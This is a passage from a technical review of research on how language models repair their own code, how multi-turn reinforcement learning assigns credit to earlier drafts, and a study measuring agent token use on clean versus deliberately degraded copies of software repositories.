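Adnan and Kuhn measured how much each further round of repair achieves. They gave 18 models one attempt and five repairs on HumanEval, then fitted the results to the curve

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt *t* and λ is the rate at which it declines. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ was 0.77, so each attempt was about 46% as effective as the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46 and the figure was 63%. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

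Some decline is inevitable, because the problems left after two rounds are the ones the model finds hardest. The researchers also tried clearing the conversation partway through and giving the model only the original task, within the same total of six attempts. They tested nine models with two restart points each, and accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. The two exceptions lost less than a point, which on HumanEval is a single problem. The models could therefore solve some of the remaining problems, and had failed partly because they were continuing from the failed program and its conversation. *Blueprint2Code*, a multi-agent system for writing programs, similarly abandons a program after five failed repairs and starts again from its next-best plan.

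The results are less informative about models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning version of Phi-4 gained 22 points from repair, compared with 10 for the ordinary version, but it started 24 points lower. Adnan and Kuhn partly attribute the low start to answers that were difficult to parse, so some of the gain may have come from fixing the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved 94% of the problems on the first attempt and the rest in about one more, so there was no decline to measure. Far stronger models have since replaced it, and HumanEval is too easy to show how well they repair their own code.

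### What the failing program adds

A repair prompt usually combines the failing code, the test results and a request to try again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated these components. He used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 model-problem pairs in which none of the model's eight earlier attempts had passed the visible tests. The model got four new attempts at each problem under each condition, and a pair counted as solved only if at least one of those attempts passed both the visible and the hidden tests. A placebo condition replaced the test results with generic advice that had the same layout and number of bullet points.

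| Shown in addition to the task | Pairs solved | Average prompt length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 26 | 406 |
| Failing code and test results | 26 | 1,483 |
| Notice of failure, no code | 23 | 478 |
| Test results only | 15 | 655 |
| Failing code and placebo advice | 11 | 1,476 |
| Failing code only | 8 | 1,290 |

Models shown only their failing code were much less likely to succeed than models starting from scratch. Adding real test results raised the success rate to about the same level as starting from scratch, but no higher. İşcan suggests that the failed program may anchor the model, making it more likely to repeat the same mistake. He does not claim to have proved this, because including the code also made the prompt longer, which might itself have hurt performance.

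Fresh attempts and full repair prompts each solved 26 pairs, but only six of those pairs were the same. In a later breakdown, repair did better when the failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, and fresh attempts did better when it passed none. That fits the sensible rule of fixing a near miss and discarding a hopeless draft. But when İşcan ran new tests on the near misses, the two strongest kinds of feedback did no better than placebo text.

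In his follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), prompts with information about the model's errors produced a program that passed the visible tests in 10 of 40 hard cases, compared with 12 for placebo prompts. The sample is too small to show that the two kinds of prompt work equally well, and neither study is strong evidence about large models, which understand code far better. GPT-4, for example, could turn a good explanation into a working repair about half the time.

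### Repairing clear and unclear code

If diagnosis is the bottleneck, clear code should help, because a bug is a difference between what code does and what its author intended, and good names record the intention. In `longest_streak`, a reader can tell from the name `best` that the variable should hold the longest streak so far. A reader who sees that it ignores the final streak has found the fault. If the function were called `f` and the variable `b`, nothing in the code would look wrong, because the same lines correctly find the longest streak that ended in a missed day.

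None of the self-repair experiments above tested this. Olausson and colleagues varied who explained the failure, İşcan varied what the model saw, and Adnan and Kuhn varied when it started over. They all left the failing program as the model had written it. Other researchers have varied the clarity of buggy code, but in programs the model had not written.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find faults, but not whether they could repair them. They planted simple faults in 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to name the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they changed the program without altering its behaviour and asked again. The models found the fault in 22% of these second tests. They found it 29% of the time when the change was misleading variable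 names, 26% when it was misleading comments and 20% when it was added code that had no effect.

The 78% probably overstates the harm. The researchers kept only the cases in which a model had been right once, and a model can answer differently when asked twice about the same program, so some of the misses might have happened without any change. Better evidence is that average accuracy fell from 43% to 29% as the number of changes to a Python program rose from one to eight. Code order matters as well as clarity. Reordering the functions in a Java file lowered accuracy by 83%, even though every name and every line inside the functions stayed the same. The models also found faults near the top of a file far more often than faults near the bottom. An agent could therefore benefit from putting important code first, even if no human reader would find that clearer.

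Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair*, tested repair itself by rewriting buggy Java functions in nine ways that reflect common differences in programmers' habits, such as renaming variables, adding irrelevant comments, leaving unused variables and turning one kind of loop into another. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real projects, repair was unstable for 40 to 56% of the rewritten programs, depending on the model. On the small programs in QuixBugs, the share was 75% for CodeGemma 7B but only 5% for Mistral Large, the strongest of the four models. Rabbi (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, also found that the performance of five specialised repair models fell by more than half under several rewrites that did not change what the code did.

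Xue and colleagues then trained another model to make code more readable before repair, which improved robustness by 7 to 49%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model should tidy code before fixing it. However, the tidying model learned from programs the researchers had rewritten, so it may mostly have learned to reverse those changes. It might help less with the ordinary untidiness of a program that a model wrote quickly.

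A direct test of whether readability helps would start with a model's own failed drafts. Researchers would make a clear and an unclear version of each, with the same bug, and have the same model repair both. They would also have the model start over with the same token budget, to see whether repairing either version works better than writing a new program.

### Why short programs are a weak test

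Even that test would probably show only a small benefit on programs this short. As with the contest solutions, good structure doesn't save the model any searching. The prompt also includes the task description, which states what `longest_streak` should return, so the model can work out what the code is meant to do even if every name is useless. In a large project, an individual function may have no such description, and its name may be the best statement of its purpose.

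Being able to start again also reduces the harm from unclear code. In the earlier invented example, two fresh attempts use as much compute as one repair and succeed 36% of the time. Suppose repair succeeds 40% of the time on clear code and 20% on unclear code. Writing unclear code would then lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points if the model had to repair it, but by only 4 if the model could discard it and start again. If repair succeeded only 30% of the time even on clear code, the model would do better to start again in both cases, and clarity would make no difference. In the payoff formula, easy rewriting reduces Δp, the gain in later success from readable code.

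The balance changes as the program grows. Suppose the program is 20,000 tokens long and its full description takes 3,000. The test output, the explanation and the corrected function still total 500 tokens. If the structure is clear, the model can find the fault by reading one 2,000-token module instead of all 20,000 tokens.

| Program | Repair (tokens) | Fresh attempt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 500 |
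| Long, clear structure | 5,500 | 23,000 |
| Long, unclear structure | 23,500 | 23,000 |

For the long program, repair takes less than a quarter as many tokens as a rewrite if the code is clear, and slightly more if it is not. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so in practice repair would still be somewhat cheaper even for the unclear version. A rewrite can also break features that already work. If the program has ten features and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right again, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

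## Training models on several rounds of test feedback

The self-repair experiments tested models without further training. Training could change the result, because a model that practises on thousands of write-and-repair episodes might learn to write first drafts that are easy to repair. It can learn this only if the reward for a successful repair also affects how it writes the draft before it. Some training methods apply the reward to the first draft in this way, and others are designed not to.

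### Credit for earlier turns

A turn here is one complete response from the model, usually a whole program, followed by its test results. Suppose a model fails the tests on its first two turns, passes them on its third, and receives a reward of 1. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much credit each response should get for that reward.

The simplest rule credits a response with every reward that follows it. Developers can shrink later rewards with a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward once for each turn of delay.

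| Discount factor | Credit for turn 1 | Credit for turn 2 | Credit for turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training makes a response more likely if it earns more credit than the model usually gets on such a problem. You can't tell from a single episode which part of the response deserved the credit. If a first draft with a clear variable name and a faulty loop earns more credit than usual, the update makes both more likely.

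The clear name gains an advantage only over many episodes, and only if drafts with clear names lead to success more often. If they lead to success 60% of the time and other drafts 50%, and every success comes on the third turn, the average credit for the first draft differs by 0.10 when γ is 1, by about 0.08 when γ is 0.9, and not at all when γ is 0. Mild discounting therefore does little harm in a three-turn episode. In a 50-turn episode, a γ of 0.9 would give the first turn less than 1% of the final reward.

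### One reward for up to three attempts

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential example from Meta AI, trained Llama models on CodeContests, a collection of difficult programming contest problems. The model writes a program, which the system runs on a few public tests. If any fails, the model sees the results and tries again, up to a total of three attempts. Once the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the system also runs private tests that the model never sees. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails.

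The researchers did not discount this reward, and they gave every token in a response the same credit. Training therefore reinforces a first draft that fails but leads to a correct program, along with the names and structure the draft happened to use.

To see what the extra turns contributed, the researchers trained the same models with the same procedure on single attempts without feedback. They tested each model both with three independent attempts and with three successive attempts that used feedback. The table gives the share of the 165 test problems solved.

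| Model and training | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8B, single-turn training | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8B, multi-turn training | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| 70B, no further training | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70B, single-turn training | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70B, multi-turn training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

With test feedback, the 8B model solved 16.0% of the problems after multi-turn training and 10.9% after single-turn training, a difference of about eight problems. The larger model scored about seven percentage points higher with multi-turn training than with single-turn training.

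These gains could come from better first drafts, better repairs or both. Gehring and colleagues found clear signs of better repair. Before training, the models often repeated the same program even when the feedback showed its error. After training, they made larger changes and fixed more errors, and they did worse when the researchers replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem.

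The researchers also paired the single-turn 8B model with a second model trained only to repair its programs. Together they solved 12.6% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the one model that learned both jobs. Joint training may have taught the model to write drafts that were easier for it to fix, or it may simply have made the model better at repair. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The larger edits after training suggest that the model was replacing much of its earlier code, in which case the clarity of that code would matter less.

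So this reward can reach the style of a first draft, but style has little chance to matter in contest programs this short.

### When one turn can fix any mistake

*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) argues that rewards don't need to be passed back to earlier turns. Its method, μCode, relies on the claim that code generation is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a model can get from any intermediate program to a correct one in a single turn.

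The formal definition uses the advantage of an action, which is the total reward it leads to minus the total for the best available action, assuming ideal choices from then on. A task is one-step recoverable if no single action, however bad, costs more than one turn's maximum reward, here 1. For a problem *x*, an interaction history *s* and a new program *y*, the researchers write the advantage as

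A\*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′),

where R is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and the maximum is over all programs *y′* the model could write. The history appears nowhere on the right-hand side. Because the model submits a complete program each turn, the problem alone determines whether that program is correct, and nothing in an earlier draft can make a correct program wrong.

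If that account is complete, readable intermediate code has no training value. An ideal model could ignore its failed draft and write the correct program from the problem description, so a clear draft would help it no more than an unreadable one, and Δp in the payoff formula would be zero.

μCode's training procedure also removes any incentive that might remain. The model attempts each problem over up to three turns, and a second model, the verifier, learns from the test results to score programs. For each problem, the procedure picks the highest-scoring program from all the attempts and trains the first model to write that program at every turn, whatever draft came before. A draft that was easy to fix earns nothing for it.

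Without any selection among candidates at test time, the 8B model trained this way solved 62.3% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while a model trained on its own successful multi-turn attempts solved 57.7%. On HumanEval, the first model solved slightly fewer problems than the second, 57.9% compared with 59.8%.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that later rewards are unnecessary on problems of this size. It collects attempts of up to three turns from a reference model and cuts them off at different points. The model in training then writes only the next program and receives a reward for that program's own test results. On LiveCodeBench, this raised the success rates of two 8B models by 9.0 and 6.2 points, at least matching two methods that train on whole multi-turn episodes. If the form of early drafts had mattered much for later success,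 a method that ignores this effect should have done worse than those two.

Still, the theory describes an ideal model, and what real models have already written influences what they write next. The small models in İşcan's experiment solved far fewer problems when shown their own failed code than when they started from scratch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap between ideal and real models by keeping only attempts in which the reference model reached a correct program at least once. Their mathematical guarantee also weakens as the number of turns grows.

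### Where one turn is not enough

The argument for one-step recoverability holds only if the model can replace the whole program in one turn and the task description contains everything that determines whether the replacement is correct. Large software projects meet neither condition.

An agent in a large repository edits only a few files at a time, so if it has scattered a billing rule across thirty files, it can't undo that in a single response. The lost reward can also exceed the limit in the definition. Suppose eight later tasks build on the billing program, each worth a reward of 1, and the poor structure makes the agent fail two that it would otherwise have passed. The early decision has then reduced the agent's total reward by 2, twice the maximum loss for a one-step recoverable task.

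Limited context causes a different problem. Suppose the second task required the agent to round refunds down, but the agent can't see that instruction when it starts the sixth. The rule still applies, and the agent can recover it only from the code, its comments or its tests. Clear code therefore preserves information that a rewrite from the latest description would lose.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence that agents can't always get back on track in one step. It gives agents a series of instructions for the same program. They often fail on an instruction when working from their own accumulated code but can follow it when they start from a correct reference version. This doesn't show that unclear code causes these failures, since the agent's version may also contain errors from earlier rounds.

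Agents are taking more turns per training episode. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose average rose from 50 to 130 during reinforcement learning. More turns give an agent more chances to reread what it has written, but they don't necessarily add later tasks, since an agent can spend all 130 turns on one bug.

### Crediting failures that lead to a fix

If every turn gets the same final reward, all the earlier failures in a successful episode get equal credit, even though one failed program may have exposed the exact input that caused the trouble and another may have contributed nothing. *MURPHY* (2025) tries to distinguish between them by testing what each failure leads to.

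*MURPHY* builds on GRPO, a common training method that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It samples eight programs for a problem. For each program that fails, it samples eight repairs from a prompt that contains the problem, the failed program and its test results. This produces a tree of up to 72 programs, in which each repair is linked to the draft it tries to fix.

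The method then passes rewards from the repairs back to the drafts under one of two rules. The first gives a draft the best score among itself and its repairs. The second averages the draft's own score with the mean score of its repairs, which it can also discount. Suppose drafts A and B each pass 40% of the tests. One of A's eight repairs passes every test, and the other seven still pass 40%, as do all of B's repairs. The first rule gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.4. The second, without discounting, gives A about 0.44 and B 0.4.

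This method comes closest of those here to rewarding a model for writing code that it can work with later. Each repair prompt includes the failed program, so if clear code makes repairs succeed more often, a clear draft will tend to receive more reward than an unclear one. Comparing drafts for the same problem also removes the effect of the problem's difficulty.

But many things besides readability make a draft easy to repair. A program that passes nine tests out of ten needs less fixing than one that passes none, whatever its variables are called. Eight repairs also give only a rough estimate of how often repair works. If it works 40% of the time on one draft and 20% on another, the standard error of the difference between their observed success rates is about 22 points, larger than the true gap. The best-score rule also barely distinguishes between drafts once repair becomes reliable. With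 eight tries, drafts whose repairs work 60% and 80% of the time will both almost always produce at least one success, so they earn nearly the same credit.

The method improved repair. When OLMo-2 7B was allowed three attempts at each HumanEval problem, its success rate was 6.2 points higher than with the best competing method. *MURPHY* also beat μCode in every three-attempt comparison on HumanEval and MBPP. The best-score rule outperformed the averaging rule by 10 points with OLMo-2 on HumanEval but by only about 1 point with Qwen3 1.7B, a difference within the variation between runs.

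These gains are in tension with the finding in *COBALT* that ignoring later rewards does not hurt performance. The two papers used different models and compared against different methods, and μCode differs from *MURPHY* in more than how it assigns credit. Even if crediting useful failures does help, the cause could be better feedback or more nearly correct drafts, with no change in the code's readability.

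### Keeping the first attempt strong

Rewarding later success could also train a model to make weak first attempts and rely heavily on feedback. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *MusaCoder*, their work on GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. If the reward depends only on the final or best attempt, a model that fails once and then fixes its program gets the same reward as one that succeeds immediately. Heavy reliance on feedback matters to Moore Threads, the chip maker behind the work, because every extra turn takes time to compile and run.

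Their remedy, PrimeEcho, ties most of the reward to the first attempt:

reward = α × first score + (1 − α) × best score + early-success bonus.

They set α to 0.75 and allow up to three turns. A kernel that doesn't compile scores −1, and a correct one scores 1 or more, depending on its speed. Without the speed and early-success bonuses, a model that succeeds on the first turn earns 1. If its first kernel doesn't compile but a later one is correct, it earns −0.5, and if none compile, it earns −1. A reward based only on the best attempt would be 1 in both of the first two cases. The multi-turn stage updates the model only on its first response, so later turns affect training only by changing that response's reward.

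Removing PrimeEcho lowered the 27B model's average success rate from 88.6% to 83.5%, which supports using it. But the comparison doesn't report first-attempt accuracy separately, so it doesn't show that first attempts became weaker for the reason the researchers give.

Other evidence on the warning is mixed. In early experiments by Gehring and colleagues, models sometimes produced invalid code in responses before the final one, which may have been a version of the problem. They added a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code. Multi-turn training lowered the 8B model's score on independent attempts from 11.6% to 9.5% on the test set, but raised it from 9.4% to 16.2% on the validation set. The 70B model improved on the test set and barely changed on the validation set. In *MURPHY*, first-attempt performance mostly did not fall.

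PrimeEcho weakens the incentive to write readable code. It pushes the model to be right the first time, which does not require clear code, and it reduces the credit for a draft that is easy to fix. In the previous section's hypothetical example, repair succeeds 40% of the time on clear code and 20% on unclear code. For that example, the table shows how much more credit a clear first draft would earn than an unclear one under each rule, assuming that both drafts fail every test, failure scores 0, success scores 1, and no discounting or bonuses apply.

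| What determines the first draft's credit | Extra credit for a clear draft |
|---|---|
| The final result after one repair | 0.20 |
| The best result from eight repairs | 0.15 |
| The average of its own score and its repairs' mean score | 0.10 |
| Its own score (75%) and the best score after one repair (25%) | 0.05 |
| Its own score only | 0 |

Each method rescales its rewards before updating the model, so the figures show only how much of the repair's success each rule passes back. They are also based on the assumption of a large gap between clear and unclear code, which no self-repair experiment has demonstrated.

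### Effects on code quality

No one yet knows whether multi-turn training makes a model's code more or less readable. A search of research preprints available in early October 2026 found no experiment that measured code quality before and after such training, or that rewarded a model based on how well a later agent could extend its code. The methods above judge programs by their test results, and *MusaCoder* also judges them by their speed. Such omissions are typical of the field. Of the 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests*, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

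The review points to one possible side effect, citing work by Liu and colleagues that shows GRPO is biased towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones. Longer reasoning need not mean longer programs, however, and the review identifies no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning produces verbose code.

For the before-and-after experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model on single attempts and another on several rounds of feedback, then give both copies the same problems and tests. A third, unchanged model would then try to extend the programs that pass every test. If programs from the copy trained on several rounds proved easier to extend, that training would have improved something beyond correctness. Failing programs must be excluded because a copy that makes fewer mistakes would otherwise appear to write clearer code. The comparison would also need problems that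 both copies can solve, or one copy's programs might be easier to extend only because they solve easier problems.

Rewarding a model for how well others can build on its code would go further. The writer would finish a program, a second agent with a fresh context would try to add a feature, and the writer would earn part of its reward from the second agent's success. Unlike an explicit quality reward, this needs no definition of good code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) already measures success on later tasks this way, but to evaluate models rather than train them. The second agent should be a different model, because a model that did both jobs might learn private conventions that help it but confuse other readers.

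The number of tokens required is a serious obstacle. *EvoCode-Bench* used about 24.4 billion tokens over 3,657 multi-round runs, or nearly 7 million per run. At that rate, the 10,000 episodes needed in the earlier example to detect a small benefit from readable code would take about 67 billion tokens.

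## The same task on clean and messy copies of a repository

Short programs are a weak test of good structure. A better test is to give one agent the same task in two copies of a full project that behave identically but differ in how clean their code is. Such pairs don't occur naturally, so Trivedi and Olivier Schmitt, who work for the code-analysis company SonarSource, built six for a study published in May 2026.

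### Building the pairs

SonarSource sells SonarQube, a program that checks source code against a set of rules and reports each violation as an issue, such as an overly complex function or a block of commented-out code. In each pair, the cleaner copy is the one with fewer issues.

Three pairs started as clean, private SonarSource projects, which a pipeline of agents then degraded. One agent got the project to compile and pass its tests, and a second looked for directories worth degrading. A third introduced issues there by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding code the program never uses. The pipeline reran the tests after each pass and rejected any pass that broke them. Rather than sabotage, the researchers wanted code that a team without reviews or automated checks might have written.

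The other three pairs started as public projects with many issues: BCEL, a Java library for working with compiled programs; Genie, a service that launches computing jobs; and CKAN, software for publishing data. Here an agent fixed the issues SonarQube listed, module by module, without changing the programs' behaviour, but left a few of the largest tangled functions and classes alone.

| Project | Original state | Issues per 1,000 lines (clean / messy) | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines (clean / messy) |
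|---|---|---|---|
| sonar-sca | Clean | 0.7 / 20.7 | 30.6 / 56.5 |
| sonar-caas-poc | Clean | 0.6 / 27.2 | 179.8 / 218.9 |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | Clean | 4.4 / 34.4 | 34.0 / 216.5 |
| BCEL | Messy | 12.6 / 49.5 | 102.8 / 108.3 |
| Genie | Messy | 1.3 / 10.8 | 22.2 / 23.5 |
| CKAN | Messy | 7.5 / 27.5 | 69.3 / 76.5 |

In the three public projects, cleaning removed most of the issues but lowered cognitive complexity by only 5 to 9%, because splitting a large function mostly moves its complexity into smaller ones. Degrading the private projects changed complexity much more, up to sixfold. Because those projects were private, the model couldn't have seen them in training. But every degraded project was private and every cleaned one was public, so a difference in results between the two groups could come from the method or from the model's familiarity with the code.

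Both copies in a pair pass the same tests, apart from small adjustments where refactoring moved code, and the tests cover the same share of each copy. The copies could still differ in behaviour the tests don't check. In a Hacker News discussion of the study, some readers doubted that projects cleaned by an agent resemble code that was good from the start. Trivedi replied that the agent had a list of specific violations to remove, not a vague instruction to write better code. This makes the cleaning easier to check, but it also means that "clean" here means fewer SonarQube issues, not good design in general.

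### Tasks and hidden tests

The researchers prepared 33 tasks. Thirteen involve a single dense function or class, and 14 require changes in two or more modules. These 27 tasks all involve the parts of the project where the two copies differ most. The other six are controls, which are simple jobs in places where the copies are identical, such as adding a log message at start-up.

Agents compared the copies and drafted task outlines, and the researchers selected and edited the most plausible ones. Another agent then wrote the instructions, the hidden tests and a reference solution for each task. The instructions describe only the behaviour a user should see. For example, one Genie task is to add a tag that records which stage of a job launch failed. If the instructions named the files to edit, the agent wouldn't have to search for them, and messy code may hinder it most during that search.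 The hidden tests use each program only through its public interface, so the same tests work on both copies. A task entered the set only if the reference solution passed the tests on both copies and the unchanged project failed them.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each copy, for a total of 660 runs. It received no instructions about cleanliness.

### Equal success with fewer tokens

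The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, but it did less work on the clean copies.

| Measure | Clean compared with messy |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | −7.1% |
| Output tokens | −8.5% |
| Length of written reasoning | −11.1% |
| Conversation turns | −7.0% |
| Different files read | +3.2% |
| Returns to files already edited | −33.8% |

Input tokens include the earlier conversation, which the agent resends to the model every turn, so a long file it opens early counts many times.

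The number of returns fell in all six pairs, by between 7% and 69%. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret a return as a sign of the agent's uncertainty about its edit. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also links rereading to wasted effort. It ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more often than the cheapest, but were no more accurate than moderately expensive ones. The drop in returns may also have a more mechanical cause, since the agent has less reason to go back to any one file if cleaning spreads a large file's logic over several smaller ones.

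The results by task type suggest that this isn't the whole story.

| Task type | Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Files read | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% |
| One dense function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% |
| Controls | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% |

On multi-module tasks, the agent opened about the same number of files in both copies but returned to them half as often in the clean copy. Almost all of the token savings came from these tasks. On tasks confined to one dense function or class, the agent opened more files in the clean copy and saved no input tokens.

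The large drop in returns on the control tasks comes from three rereads in one task. The 3.8% difference in input tokens on the control tasks is more informative. It is probably due to chance, because the relevant code was identical in both copies, yet it is more than half as large as the overall saving. Chance should affect an average over 33 tasks less than an average over six, but the comparison shows how noisy these measurements are.

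### When helper functions save reading

Two tasks show why splitting up a large function can help or hurt. BCEL can print a compiled Java program as a readable list of instructions. The agent had to add a note to each instruction in this list giving its effect on the stack, where Java instructions store values for later instructions to use. In the messy copy, each of two functions handled every type of instruction in several hundred lines of code. The clean-up had split each function into about ten named helpers and a short dispatcher that only passes work to them.

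On the clean copy, the agent used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and took 32% fewer turns. It saved tokens because it could search for the right helper by name, not because the files were shorter. One file was almost the same size in both copies, and the other was longer in the clean one. Carlsen-Phelan's *Your AI bill is a code quality problem* gives the example of searching for `handleOpcodePush` instead of reading the whole function to find the part that handles "push" instructions. In the code-review study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, however, file size accounted for most or all of the saving. The BCEL task suggests that good structure can reduce how much an agent reads, even in a long file, if the agent can jump to the part it needs.

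The Genie task was to limit the number of jobs a cluster can run at once. The clean-up had added helper functions around the code that launches jobs but left the central logic as it was. On the clean copy, the agent had to deal with both the same logic and the added functions, and it used 8% more input tokens. The other measures barely changed.

Suppose a 250-line function is split into a 25-line dispatcher and ten 25-line helpers, and finding each helper takes as much work as reading 15 lines. A task that needs *k* helpers then takes as much work as reading 25 + 40*k* lines, compared with 250 before the split. That is 65 lines for one helper and 425 for all ten, so the split saves work only when a task needs five helpers or fewer. An agent that expects to extend its own code should therefore split it so that each likely change involves few helpers, and choose names it would think to search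 for later.

### The effect of comments

The paired copies also differed in their comments. The clean copy of sonar-caas-poc had 8,205 more comment lines than the messy one, because the degrading pipeline had deleted many long explanations. Comments might guide the agent to the right file or just add text to read. To test whether comments explained the results, the researchers made them as similar as they could in four pairs without changing the code. They also removed markers such as "TODO" and ran each task five times per copy.

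| Project | Input tokens, original comments | Input tokens, similar comments |
|---|---|---|
| sonar-caas-poc | +1.2% | −18.0% |
| sonar-sca | +1.3% | −8.5% |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | −29.0% | −30.6% |
| Genie | +5.2% | +3.0% |

Negative figures mean that the clean copy used fewer tokens. Little changed in sonarcloud-codedatalake and Genie, where the two copies had a similar volume of comments from the start. In the other two repositories, the clean copy used fewer tokens than the messy one once its extra comments were removed. Shorter files account for part of the 18% saving in sonar-caas-poc, but a 13% saving remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the files the agent read.

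Extra comments therefore don't explain why clean code used fewer tokens. In sonar-caas-poc they may have hidden a saving, because the agent had to read thousands of lines of explanation it didn't need. Trivedi and Schmitt don't claim this, since they made many of the changes by hand and token use varied so much between runs. If the pattern is real, a model that writes long explanations for every helper could use up some of the tokens that its clear structure saves.

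The table also shows that, with the original comments, the agent used slightly more input tokens on the clean copy in three of these four projects. This contradicts the company's own summary, *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, in which Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi write that the clean copy was cheaper to run in every pair.

### How much to trust the 7%

Token use varied widely between runs of the same task on the same copy. Among ten such runs, the highest input-token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. On one CKAN task, the runs used from 1.4 to 10.6 million tokens on the clean copy and from 1.8 to 14.3 million on the messy one. The researchers dropped runs more than 50% away from the median for their task and copy, which removed 9.7% of all runs. Even so, they warn that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. By that standard, the 8% increase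 in the Genie example is weak evidence that the helpers did any harm, while the 35% reduction in BCEL is harder to dismiss.

Results also varied by task. Leaving out the controls, the clean copy used fewer input tokens on 16 of 27 tasks and more on 11. The differences ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more, with a median of 4.5% fewer. A fair coin tossed 27 times comes up heads at least 16 times in about 22% of cases, so the count alone is not convincing. The average saving is larger than the median partly because it compares total tokens, which gives more weight to tasks that use more tokens. The drop in returns to edited files is more consistent. It appeared in all six pairs, and chance alone would make all six change in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

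The study found no effect of clean code on success, but it could easily have missed a true benefit of one or two points. Across pairs, the difference in hidden tests passed ranged from 5.0 points in favour of clean code to 6.5 points against it. That spread implies a standard error of about 1.7 points on the average. In the earlier eight-task example, a benefit of one or two points was enough to make clean code worthwhile.

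Success rates were also so high that clean code had little room to improve them, as with the strongest models in the refactoring experiments. The researchers ran a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the same tasks, but left it out of the results because it failed too often for them to compare its token use.

The hidden tests checked the new feature, but nobody checked whether the agent had broken the project's existing tests. On Hacker News, Trivedi called this an oversight and said that Sonnet 4.6 rarely causes such breakages in ordinary use. But tangled code should make them more likely, so the study may have missed part of the harm it does.

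SonarSource also has an interest in the result, and Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a third-party study. The company chose the projects, wrote the tasks and used its own product to define cleanliness. Most tasks involve the code where the copies differ most, so the average saving on everyday work in the same projects would probably be smaller. However, the researchers also published the results that went against clean code, including the Genie task and the lack of savings on dense functions.

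### How soon a clean-up pays for itself

The study counts the tokens that clean code saves but not the tokens that cleaning uses. By the payoff formula, a clean-up that affects only token use saves more tokens than it used once the number of later tasks exceeds *c*/*s*.

Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of around 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, and 7.1% of that is about 284,000 tokens. If a clean-up used 1 million tokens, the savings would exceed that after four later tasks (1,000,000 / 284,000 is about 3.5). This is only an illustration, because the 1 million figure is invented and the 7.1% saving comes from different tasks than the 4 million average.

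The result depends heavily on both figures. Cleaning BCEL removed about 2,000 issues. If each issue took 10,000 tokens to fix, an invented number, the cleanup would take 20 million tokens.

| Saving per task | Tokens saved on a 4-million-token task | Tasks to repay 1 million tokens | Tasks to repay 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% (all tasks) | 284,000 | 4 | 71 |
| 10.7% (several modules) | 428,000 | 3 | 47 |
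| 4.5% (median task) | 180,000 | 6 | 112 |
| None (one dense function or class) | 0 | Never | Never |

A model that uses half as many tokens per task would need twice as many tasks to recover the tokens spent on a clean-up. Such differences between models are common. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same problems. The comparison also changes when it is made in money, because providers usually charge less for recently processed input and more for output. Much of what clean code saves is this cheaper input, whereas a clean-up produces a lot of new code, which is billed as output. Carlsen-Phelan, who also works for SonarSource, concedes that the choice of model and the reuse of processed input affect the bill more than code quality does.

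An agent with a limited budget may also complete only part of a clean-up. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to refactor several projects with a frontier coding agent, using a common procedure and a fixed budget. The agent kept a change only if the tests still passed and the project's CodeHealth score rose. Unfinished runs raised the score by only 0.10 to 0.50 points on a ten-point scale. The largest gain was 1.76 points, which brought the Dateutil project to only 5.64.

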